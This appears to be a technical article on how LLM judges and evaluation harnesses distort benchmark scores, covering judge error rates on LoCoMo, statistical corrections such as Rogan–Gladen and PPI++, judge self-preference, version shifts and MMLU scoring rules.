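The standard LoCoMo judge can have a lower specificity than the 0.60 of B's judge, so that figure is not unrealistic. Penfieldlabs generated a deliberately wrong reply to each of the 1,540 questions, on the right topic but missing the specific details, and had GPT-4o-mini mark the replies with the settings and prompts of published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of replies with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date.

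A judge therefore has no single specificity. On LoCoMo it is about 0.37 for vague wrong answers and 0.89 for specific ones, and a system's overall figure depends on the mix. If a share v of its wrong answers are vague, then

q<sub>0</sub> = 0.37v + 0.89(1 − v)

B's 0.60 corresponds to a system in which slightly more than half of the wrong answers are vague. With the same sensitivity and the same number of correct answers, B would score 80.6% if all its errors were specific and 91.0% if they were all vague. Penfieldlabs points out that vague replies are typical of weak retrieval, which finds the right conversation but misses the detail.

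Penfieldlabs goes too far in concluding that score differences smaller than 63% are not interpretable. A judge that accepts 98% of both systems' correct answers and 63% of their wrong ones still has a J of 0.35, so it would shrink a true gap of 5 points to 1.8 but wouldn't reverse it. The greater danger is that one system's errors are vaguer than the other's.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this weakness for vague answers. The researchers tested thirteen judges, eleven language models and two simple text-matching programs, on nine models' short answers to 400 trivia questions. In a set of answers that the researchers classified by hand, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of those that named a wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of those that were incomplete. Llama-3 70B caught 96.6% and 23.3%.

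Their example of an incomplete answer lists the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", where the key has "Edward VI", "Mary I" and "Elizabeth I". Many people would accept that answer, so some of what counts as judge error is disagreement about how complete an answer has to be. A clearer marking rule could settle that disagreement.

*EverMemOS* reports a far better result for GPT-4o-mini. Five people marked each of 25 LoCoMo answers, and the judge agreed with 98.4% of their verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.891. Together, these figures imply that only about 8% of the answers, or about two of the 25, were wrong. The check therefore provides much evidence about the judge's sensitivity but very little about its specificity. The LongMemEval check, with 99.2% agreement, had about six wrong answers by the same calculation.

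The answer key also contains errors. Of the 99 that penfieldlabs found, 24 attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. Others contain invented facts, such as the Ferrari, or wrong dates. In one case a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the key gives the date of the Sunday instead.

Wrong reference answers affect the score just as judge errors do. A judge that follows a wrong key rejects correct replies, which lowers its sensitivity, and accepts replies that repeat the key's mistake, which lowers its specificity. With 99 wrong answers in the key, an otherwise perfect judge would have a sensitivity of 0.936, hence the 93.6% ceiling that penfieldlabs calculated. In practice a score may exceed this ceiling, because a generous judge may accept a correct reply that contradicts the key, such as "a red sports car" where the key says a Ferrari, if both are on the same topic.

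Errors in the answer key don't necessarily lower every system's score by the same amount. On the 24 questions where the key has the wrong speaker, answers from a memory layer that tracks speakers correctly will contradict the key, while answers from one that confuses them may match it.

A second check of the answer key found a similar error rate. For *LazyMem* (2026), a paper on another memory system, three experts checked every verdict on 314 LoCoMo questions and 100 LongMemEval questions. They found 19 wrong reference answers in the LoCoMo set, or 6.1%. On LazyMem's own answers, the judge made no errors on LongMemEval, and its only errors on LoCoMo were rejections of correct answers. After the experts corrected the verdicts for all the systems, the two versions of LazyMem still ranked first and second among the practical methods.

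Incomplete reference answers are harder to count. *Mnemosyne* (2025), which presents a memory system for small devices, reviews several open-domain answers that the judge had rejected and finds them valid, in many cases better than the key. One was "Mechanical Engineering", which, according to the paper, the conversation supports. But the review covered only rejected answers, so it could only raise Mnemosyne's score. A fair review would also include a sample of the accepted answers.

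### Marking the same answers twice

Re-grading stored answers with a second judge shows how much a score depends on the choice of judge. The score cannot change by more than the share of verdicts on which the two judges disagree. The gap between two systems' scores cannot change by more than the sum of the judges' disagreement rates on each system.

MemFlow reports a check in which GPT-4o re-graded 300 answers that GPT-4o-mini had marked. The two judges agreed on 85.7% of them. GPT-4o accepted 35 answers that GPT-4o-mini had rejected, which leaves about 8 disagreements in the other direction. Switching to GPT-4o would therefore raise the score by about 9 points on this sample. GPT-4o-mini was the stricter judge here but was very lenient with LoCoMo's generous prompt, so a model's strictness as a judge depends on its instructions.

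*MemFlow* argues that GPT-4o would raise all the scores equally, leaving the gaps between systems unchanged. The formula for p shows why that is unlikely. Replacing the strict judge in the example with the lenient one adds 7.8 points to A's score and 9.4 to B's, because B gives more wrong answers for the lenient judge to accept. The gap narrows, but the order stays the same if each judge's error rates don't depend on the system.

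Two larger studies used the same two models as judges on very different kinds of work. Berriche and colleagues graded the cybersecurity benchmarks in their audit with GPT-5.4, then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-grade the stored answers of nine of the ten models tested. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Sonnet 4.6 as the main judge and GPT-5.4 as the second. Its tasks came from requests that employees at an AI startup had made to an agent, such as analysing a spreadsheet or preparing slides. The judges score the finished files on five qualities, including accuracy and practical usefulness. The study tested 32 combinations of a language model and an agent harness, the software that gives the model its tools.

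| | Cybersecurity audit | EnterpriseClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the judges marked | Mostly multiple-choice answers | Documents, spreadsheets, slides and web pages |
| Form of the mark | Correct or incorrect | A quality score |
| Marks compared | 437,508 | 1,853 for text and 1,428 for visual work |
| Agreement between judges | 99.6% of verdicts identical | Correlation of 0.918 for text and 0.866 for visual work |
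| Effect on the ranking | Almost none (rank correlation 0.98) | Top and bottom tiers stable, middle changed |

In the cybersecurity audit, re-grading changed no model's score by more than 0.22 points. About 85% of the main judge's work was on multiple-choice questions, where it only had to find the chosen letter and compare it with the key. Berriche and colleagues also tested the judge on difficult cases, such as replies that mention several answers without settling on one. Two people checked 120 of its verdicts and found 113 (94.2%) correct, so even in this audit the judge was less reliable when it had to interpret the reply. The re-grading left out one small task, naming the attacker behind an incident, where one group can have several aliases.

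In EnterpriseClawBench, stronger judge models generally gave lower scores than weaker ones for the same work, and Zhong and colleagues advise against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard. Strong systems stayed near the top and weak ones near the bottom whichever capable judge scored them. The order in the middle changed, probably because small shifts are enough to reorder systems with similar scores, and it changed more for visual work than for text.

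Two judges can agree with each other and still disagree with people. Zhong and colleagues had people score 48 pieces of work, half text and half visual. Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.790 with the human scores on the text pieces and −0.259 on the visual pieces, where Sonnet's average score was 0.492 and the human average was 0.666. With only 24 visual pieces, the negative correlation could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that Sonnet prefers worse work. But it also gives no reason to trust the visual scores, even though a second model largely reproduced them.

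Thakur and colleagues found in 2024 that a judge can rank models well even when its scores are inaccurate. Some judges agreed with people on more than 90% of individual answers but still gave scores more than 10 points away from the human ones. The best judges came within 5 points. A program that only checked whether a reference answer appeared anywhere in the reply ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. It misjudged many answers, but its errors affected the models similarly enough to keep them in order.

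A newer or larger judge is not always a better one. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of the MiniMax model, on four datasets. Of the upgrades from one size or release to the next, only the one from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a robust improvement. A team that upgrades its judge may therefore change its scores without making them more accurate. Yang and colleagues also found that combining repeated verdicts from one judge helps little when it repeats its errors. Combining different models works better. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests of sentiment and toxicity ratings, averaging three models reduced the deviation from human ratings by more than a third.

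The choice of judge hardly matters when the answers are short, the key is clear and the instructions leave little to interpret. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's 60 judges all agreed on 429 of the 600 answers, even though the questions were difficult. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, two judges that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time. The choice matters most for open-ended work that the judge scores against a rubric, a list of qualities to assess. Even the numerical scale affects those scores. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed only the scale on which judges rated toxicity, the average rating shifted by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

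LoCoMo and LongMemEval fall between these extremes. Their reference answers are mostly short, but the replies are free text and may be incomplete, so many of the marks depend on the marking rule. Changing the judge could erase a 4-point gap between two memory systems if the judges disagreed on 14% of the answers, as in MemFlow's sample, but not if they disagreed on 0.4%, as in the cybersecurity audit.

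### Correcting a score for judge errors

If the judge's error rates are known, one can solve the formula for p to get the true accuracy. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges:

θ = (p + q<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1)

For system B, this gives (0.864 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.464 / 0.58 = 0.80, its true accuracy. The same calculation corrects A's score from 81.5% to 85%, so A correctly ranks above B.

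In practice, nobody knows the judge's error rates in advance, so people have to mark a sample of the answers, called the calibration set, and compare their verdicts with the judge's. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9 that reports an accuracy of 30%. Getting a 95% interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 human labels, even with an unlimited number of test questions. Fewer labels are enough if people choose the answers that reduce the uncertainty most. For A, which is mostly right, that means labelling mainly correct answers, because an error in estimating the judge's sensitivity affects A's score far more than one in estimating its specificity.

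The corrected score is only as accurate as the error rates used to compute it. Suppose B's developers measured specificity on wrong names and dates and got 0.89, when the true figure for B's mix of errors was 0.60. The corrected score would be (0.864 + 0.89 − 1) / 0.87, or 86.7%, which is slightly further from the true accuracy than the uncorrected 86.4%. The formula also divides by J, so a weak judge magnifies uncertainty in the inputs.

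Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's average score and subtracts the judge's average error on the answers that people have also marked. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human marks and uses the judge only to adjust them:

θ = h + λ(p<sub>u</sub> − p<sub>h</sub>)

Here h is the accuracy from human marks on the marked sample, p<sub>h</sub> is the judge's figure for the same sample, and p<sub>u</sub> is the judge's figure for the unmarked rest. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. When λ is 0, the estimate uses human marks alone, and when λ is 1, it is ordinary PPI.

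Suppose people mark 200 of B's 500 answers and accept 79%. The judge accepts 85.5% of those 200 and 87% of the other 300, or 86.4% overall. The labelled answers were apparently a little harder than the rest, so the estimate should be slightly higher than 79%. With B's error rates, the best weight for the 1.5-point difference between the two groups is about 0.47, which gives 79 + 0.47 × 1.5 = 79.7%.

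Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods and proved that PPI gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Their variance formulas give these margins for B, with 200 answers marked by people and 300 by the judge only:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human marks alone | ±5.5 points |
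| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.0 points |
| PPI | ±5.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.7 points |

With a judge this lenient, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone. PPI++ is more precise than the human labels alone, but the judge's 300 extra verdicts help only as much as about 76 more human labels would. Even with 200 human labels per system, the margin of error on the difference between A and B would be about 6 points, too wide to confirm A's 5-point lead.

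PPI and PPI++ need human marks on a random sample of the system's own answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use a calibration set with a different share of correct answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on that set as on the system's answers. It is therefore the only one of these methods that an outsider can apply to a published score without having the answers, but the outsider must assume that the borrowed error rates fit the system. That assumption is risky, because in the LoCoMo audit the same judge's specificity ranged from 0.37 to 0.89 depending on the kind of wrong answer.

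## Why using the same judge may still not make scores comparable

If different judges distort a comparison, the obvious cure is to mark both systems' answers with one judge. That keeps the two systems in the right order as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both. The case for comparing any two scores from the same judge rests on three premises:

1. The judge makes errors at the same rates on every system's answers.
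2. The judge marks in the same way whenever someone uses it.
3. Enough questions will average out whatever error remains.

Researchers have tested each of these and found settings where it fails.

### Errors that depend on the system

Systems A and B again have true accuracies of 85% and 80%, but the same judge now marks both. It accepts 98% of the correct answers from each. It rejects 95% of A's wrong answers, which are terse and specific (a wrong date, for example), but only 60% of B's, which are vague.

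| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Correct answers accepted | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0.75% | 8.0% |
| Reported accuracy | 84.1% | 86.4% |

B scores 2.35 points higher than A, although A's true accuracy is 5 points higher and both teams used the same judge, prompt and answer key. A's extra correct answers add 4.9 points to its score, but the judge also marks some wrong answers correct, which adds 7.25 points more to B's score than to A's. With the other figures unchanged, B scores higher than A whenever the judge rejects fewer than about 72% of B's wrong answers.

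An ordinary judge can produce such a difference. At the rates penfieldlabs measured for the LoCoMo judge on specific and vague errors, A would score about 85% and B 91%. Weaker judges are more prone to this problem, because the ability to reject wrong answers declines fastest as judges get weaker. Thakur and colleagues found that correct answers are generally easier to judge than wrong ones.

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, worked out when a judge's scores are enough to rank systems without human labels. Their main condition, strong constancy, is that the judge has the same error rates on every system. If answers are either right or wrong, and the judge accepts right ones more often than wrong ones, strong constancy is enough to recover the true ranking. It isn't enough with three or more score levels, even with unlimited data.

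In a hypothetical case, system X gives a half-right answer to every question and deserves 50%. System Y gets 55% of the questions fully right and the rest wrong, so it deserves 55%. The judge marks right and wrong answers perfectly, but gives full credit to half of the half-right answers and half credit to the others. X then scores 75% and Y scores 55%, although the judge applies the same rule to both.

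LoCoMo's marks have two levels, correct and wrong, but its judge treats vague wrong answers so differently from specific ones that they behave like separate levels. The guarantee that a shared judge preserves rankings under two-level marking therefore doesn't apply to LoCoMo unless the systems make similar kinds of mistakes.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal in real data. Two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, and two larger models judged the answers. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table shows the estimates of Gemma 3's lead in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

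| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate human marks | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

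Both judges scored Qwen 2.5, the worse model, more than 11 points above Gemma 3, and their intervals exclude zero. The judges were much better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers for Qwen 2.5 than for Gemma 3. Youden's J for Mistral Large as judge was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on Gemma 3, and for Gemma 4 as judge it was 0.53 on Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 on Gemma 3. Only PPI++ put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at about three times its true size.

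The Rogan–Gladen correction made the error worse when Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models. The correction divides by J, so it also divides any mismatch in the error rates by J. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is the same for both systems, but its specificity is q<sub>0</sub> on the answers that people labelled and q<sub>0</sub>′ on the system being corrected. Then

corrected accuracy − true accuracy = (1 − θ)(q<sub>0</sub> − q<sub>0</sub>′) / J

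If the developers measure the judge only on B's answers, J is 0.58, and the error in A's corrected score is 0.15 × (0.60 − 0.95) / 0.58, or about −9 points. A's corrected score is then 76.0% and B's is its true 80%, so B's false lead grows from just over 2 points to 4. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction could be worse than no correction when J was low and differed between the models.

The results on mathematics questions more closely resemble the 4-point gaps in memory papers. The two models were almost equally accurate on these questions (a true difference of 0.3 points), and Fiedler's check found no clear difference in J between them. The uncorrected marks still put Qwen 2.5 ahead by 4.6 points with one judge and 3.8 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. A judge can therefore give one of two almost equally accurate systems a 4-point lead, even when its error rates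 look similar on both.

### Judges that rank their own family higher

A system's answers may also resemble the judge's own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. A model may rank its own answer first because it is the best, so the researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer.

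All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Five of them show how much the effect varied:

| Judge | Places higher than the other judges ranked the same answer | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

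The last column is a poor measure of self-preference because, although Claude Opus 5 almost always put itself first, the other judges mostly agreed. Hiding the models' names didn't prevent the effect. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the average self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places, so the judges were probably responding to style or to the kinds of evidence they prefer.

The judges' absolute scores on a five-point scale were less one-sided. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, while four judges scored their own at least 0.3 points higher. These differences also reflect how strict each judge is generally. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study measures disagreement with other models, not with experts.

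Judges also favor answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), judges from four open-weight families compared pairs of answers, and no judge judged its own answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three judges. Controlling for human opinions of the answers hardly changed the effect. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to the judge, with about twice the probability per token. Controlling for this predictability cut the estimated family effect by 61%, though this doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

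A judge can also make the same mistakes as related models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied judges that mark answers against their own instead of a key, so a wrong answer counts as correct if the judge gives the same one. These judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

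Two other studies found no such preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, checked whether its judges gave lower failure rates to their own families than to others and found no strong pattern. That check can miss a real preference, because a judge may overrate its own family's answers without scoring them above better answers from other families. Awuni and colleagues showed this with the Yi family, whose judge gave Yi's answers no more support than other families' answers, but 7.6 points more than the other judges gave them.

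*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) is stronger counter-evidence because it controlled for quality by subtracting human scores and the scores of judges from other families. None of its three model families showed a detectable family preference. Family preference therefore seems to depend on the judges and the task.

An answer key should leave less room for preference, since the judge compares a reply with the key instead of forming its own opinion. Ansari's and Awuni's judges had no key. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) shows how much a key matters for small judges. Without one, Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0%, so the accuracy measured with either judge was more than twice the true value. LoCoMo and LongMemEval have keys, so family preference is probably smaller there, but neither Ansari nor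 Awuni measured it on those benchmarks.

Family preference also matters less when every memory system uses the same answering model, as in Fu and colleagues' main comparison, because any bonus then goes to all of them. When the answering models differ, a small family bonus could account for a narrow gap, such as GPT-5 mini's 1.6-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro in Mastra's LongMemEval test, which used GPT-4o as the judge. It could hardly explain Gemini 3 Pro's 9-point lead over GPT-4o in that test, since the bonus would have favored GPT-4o.

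### The same judge after an update

Developers replace judges when newer versions come out, often while keeping the same prompt and leaderboard. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested how this affects scores. They had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. They kept a fixed copy of each judge so that only the version changed.

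They describe a judge's score for a proposal x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's view of the proposal on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, b raises or lowers every score, and g turns the total into a final mark. An update can change any of the three, with a different failure in each case:

- **Shifted scale.** A change in b makes the judge stricter or more lenient on everything. The order stays the same, so rescaling the old scores can repair the damage.
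- **Changed order.** A change in w makes some proposals overtake others. No rescaling can recover the new order from the old scores, and the new judge has to mark the old work again.
- **Lost resolution.** If g becomes flat, the judge gives nearly everything the same mark, and its scores are useless.

Each of the three updates mainly showed a different failure.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
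|---|---|---|---|
| Main failure | Shifted scale | Changed order | Lost resolution |
| Shift on 48 anchor proposals, in standard deviations | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on the other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 0.45 more lenient |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but it wrote a specific justification for each one, so a person reading the explanations might not have noticed. It worked normally on a separate set of code reviews. The new Gemma judge was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so its average score barely changed.

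Some of the changes in the top 30% are noise, since even an unchanged judge ranks proposals differently when it scores them twice. Updating the judge added 12 points to that turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The new Qwen and Gemma judges were better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, so an update can improve a judge and still make its scores incomparable with the old ones.

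Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of anchor items before relying on a new version of a judge. Their test checks first whether the judge can still separate good work from bad, then whether it ranks items differently, and finally whether its scale has shifted. They chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tried them on two further updates. On 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 but could still separate good work from bad, which under the test calls for rescaling. A larger sample also showed that GPT-5.5 was stricter, but by 0.73 standard deviations. In that sample, rescaling reduced disagreement between the two judges on accept-or-reject decisions from 33% to 19%.

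These were graded scores for proposals, not accuracy against an answer key, so the sizes of the shifts don't carry over to LoCoMo, but the failures have close equivalents there. A more lenient judge accepts more answers, both right and wrong. An order change would make the judge accept different kinds of answers, which can help one system more than another. A judge that lost resolution might accept almost everything, giving it a J near zero.

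The MiniMax releases that Yang and colleagues compared changed less, with accuracy at predicting human preferences moving by at most 2.2 points from one release to the next. But two judges that are each right 75% of the time can still disagree on up to half of the items if they are wrong on different ones. No judge in the study was the best on all four datasets, so a team can't choose a replacement by its average accuracy on other datasets.

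Providers eventually shut down old versions of commercial judges, so researchers can't keep using the same one indefinitely. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the first version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, and the last version of GPT-4 Turbo, one of the two best judges in Thakur and colleagues' tests. OpenAI still offers the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o and the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, the judge behind many LoCoMo scores, but will shut down all three on 14 January 2027.

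After that date, developers will no longer be able to call these judges through OpenAI's standard service. Anyone who stored a system's answers can still re-grade them with a new judge, but nobody will be able to grade a new system's answers with the old one. A new LoCoMo score will therefore be comparable with a published one only if the published system's answers were kept. The old judges' validation doesn't carry over to their replacements either. Wu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's LongMemEval verdicts against experts' judgments, but they didn't check those of GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends.

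### Why more questions don't remove judge error

In the running example, B scores 2.35 points higher than A under the same judge. With 500 questions, that gap is about one standard error, so a careful reader would call the result a tie. With 10,000 questions, the 95% interval for B's lead would run from 1.4 to 3.3 points, which would make the wrong ranking look certain.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how far this limits benchmarks that use a judge. Nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each. The systems were 14 models with three prompts apiece. Anand then split the variation in the scores into parts and calculated their reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much of the differences between systems' scores would hold up with other judges and questions:

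reliability = σ<sub>s</sub>² / (σ<sub>s</sub>² + σ<sub>si</sub>²/n<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>sj</sub>²/n<sub>j</sub> + σ<sub>sij</sub>²/(n<sub>i</sub>n<sub>j</sub>) + σ<sub>e</sub>²/(n<sub>i</sub>n<sub>j</sub>n<sub>r</sub>))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ<sub>s</sub>² | Differences between systems that hold across judges and questions |
| σ<sub>si</sub>² | Differences in which questions suit which systems |
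| σ<sub>sj</sub>² | Differences in which systems each judge scores higher |
| σ<sub>sij</sub>² | Differences specific to one system, question and judge |
| σ<sub>e</sub>² | Differences between repeated scores of the same answer |
| n<sub>i</sub>, n<sub>j</sub>, n<sub>r</sub> | Numbers of questions, judges and repeats |

With one judge, n<sub>j</sub> is 1. As the number of questions grows, every term divided by n<sub>i</sub> shrinks towards zero, and only one source of error is left:

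reliability limit = σ<sub>s</sub>² / (σ<sub>s</sub>² + σ<sub>sj</sub>²)

The number of questions doesn't appear in the limit, because a judge's preference for a system affects that system's average on every set of questions. If a judge scores system B half a point too high on average, asking 10,000 questions instead of 500 only measures that half point more precisely. Adding judges helps, because σ<sub>sj</sub>² is divided by the number of judges.

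On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat tasks, the limit was 0.600 with all nine judges. Variation in the judges' preferences was two thirds as large as the variation between systems. The nine included a deliberately weak judge, an old one and a duplicate of another judge run through a different provider. With only the six current judges, the limit rose to 0.798, just below the 0.8 that researchers usually treat as adequate. Reaching 0.8 with 30 questions took 25 judges based on the full set and five based on the current six. The other three question sets had limits between 0.829 and 0.929 with the six current judges, so a single good judge can be reliable enough on some benchmarks.

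The instructions also mattered. When Anand replaced the general 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's prompt and 1-to-10 scale, and added its reference answers for some categories, the limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

These limits apply to graded scores of open-ended answers, and a benchmark with short reference answers may have a higher limit. The formula also somewhat understates how well judges agree on rankings. A strict judge and a lenient judge can agree on whether A or B is better but give different gaps between them, and the formula counts that difference as disagreement.

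In another way the formula is too optimistic, because it can't detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge accepts B's vague answers, σ<sub>sj</sub>² is small, the limit is close to 1, and B still ranks above A. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* suggests that shared errors are common. Its nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.391, which gives an effective number of independent votes of

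9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were all wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item on average. When Yang and colleagues took a majority of five votes from a single judge, Qwen3-1.7B, its accuracy on one dataset rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Anand also asked judges which of two answers was better, instead of asking them to score each answer. Four judges compared each system with GPT-4o mini on 24 questions and saw every pair in both orders. The judges agreed more closely about the systems, which raised the single-judge limit to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1. The final test included only 11 systems, and leaving out the oldest models lowered the limit slightly, to between 0.954 and 0.974.

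In pairwise comparison, judges can also favour an answer because of its position. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. Rerunning the test in the same order would not reveal this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but strongly favoured one position.

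Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of that bias, but the remaining noise is large. Anand estimates that with one judge and 500 questions, two systems' win rates must differ by about 10 points before the difference is distinguishable from chance. Pairwise judging could help decide whether A or B answers better, but it produces win rates rather than accuracies, so it can't show whether the published 82% and 86% are correct.

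## Prompts, answer extraction and scoring rules in the evaluation harness

A program can check the answers to a multiple-choice test without a judge, but the score still depends on the evaluation harness. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by the AI company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had far lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's paper. MMLU is a knowledge test with 57 subjects and four options per question. LLaMA-65B scored 48.8% on the leaderboard and 63.7% in the paper.

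Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes a test of eight models on three public implementations of MMLU. Their prompts differed only slightly. One omitted the line naming the subject, for example, and two put "Question:" before the question. The larger difference was how each program decided which option the model had chosen:

- The original code, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's next token and took the highest.
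- HELM, Stanford's evaluation harness, took the most probable next token of any kind and marked it correct only if it was the right letter.
- The harness from the non-profit EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, letter and text together.

In one of Hugging Face's examples, the model gave the correct letter a higher probability than the other three letters, but gave the word "Zygote" the highest probability. The original code counts this answer as correct, and HELM counts it as wrong.

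| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B came third under the first two programs and first under EleutherAI's. The strongest models lost up to 15 points under EleutherAI's rule while the weakest gained 7 to 10, so adding a constant could not convert one kind of score into the other. Contributors to EleutherAI's harness then rewrote its MMLU scoring to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard.

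*Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) ran 25 models with one standard set-up and compared the results with the developers' own figures. All eight proprietary models scored lower than their developers had reported, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Sixteen of the 17 open models came within 1.8 points of their developers' figures. Many developers had not published enough about their prompts for outsiders to find the cause of the differences. Mai and Liang also criticise a Google comparison that set Gemini Ultra's 90.04%, obtained with an elaborate prompting method, against GPT-4's score from an ordinary prompt with five worked examples. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

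### Option likelihoods and generated answers

The scoring rules in the MMLU dispute fall into two groups. In likelihood scoring, the harness computes the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable as its answer. In generative scoring, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for the chosen option.

For an option made of tokens t<sub>1</sub> to t<sub>n</sub>, the log-likelihood is

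L = log P(t<sub>1</sub> | prompt) + log P(t<sub>2</sub> | prompt, t<sub>1</sub>) + … + log P(t<sub>n</sub> | prompt, t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>n−1</sub>)

Log-probabilities are never positive, so long options tend to get lower totals. Some harnesses compensate by dividing the total by the number of tokens, which can change the option selected. Suppose one option has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has ten tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The short option has the higher total (−2.77 versus −5.11), but the long option has the higher average (−0.51 versus −0.69).

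With likelihood scoring, the harness doesn't have to find an answer in free text, and it gets the same result every time because nothing is sampled (*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, 2026). But many commercial providers don't reveal token probabilities, which is why Mai and Liang switched HELM to having models generate the answer letter.

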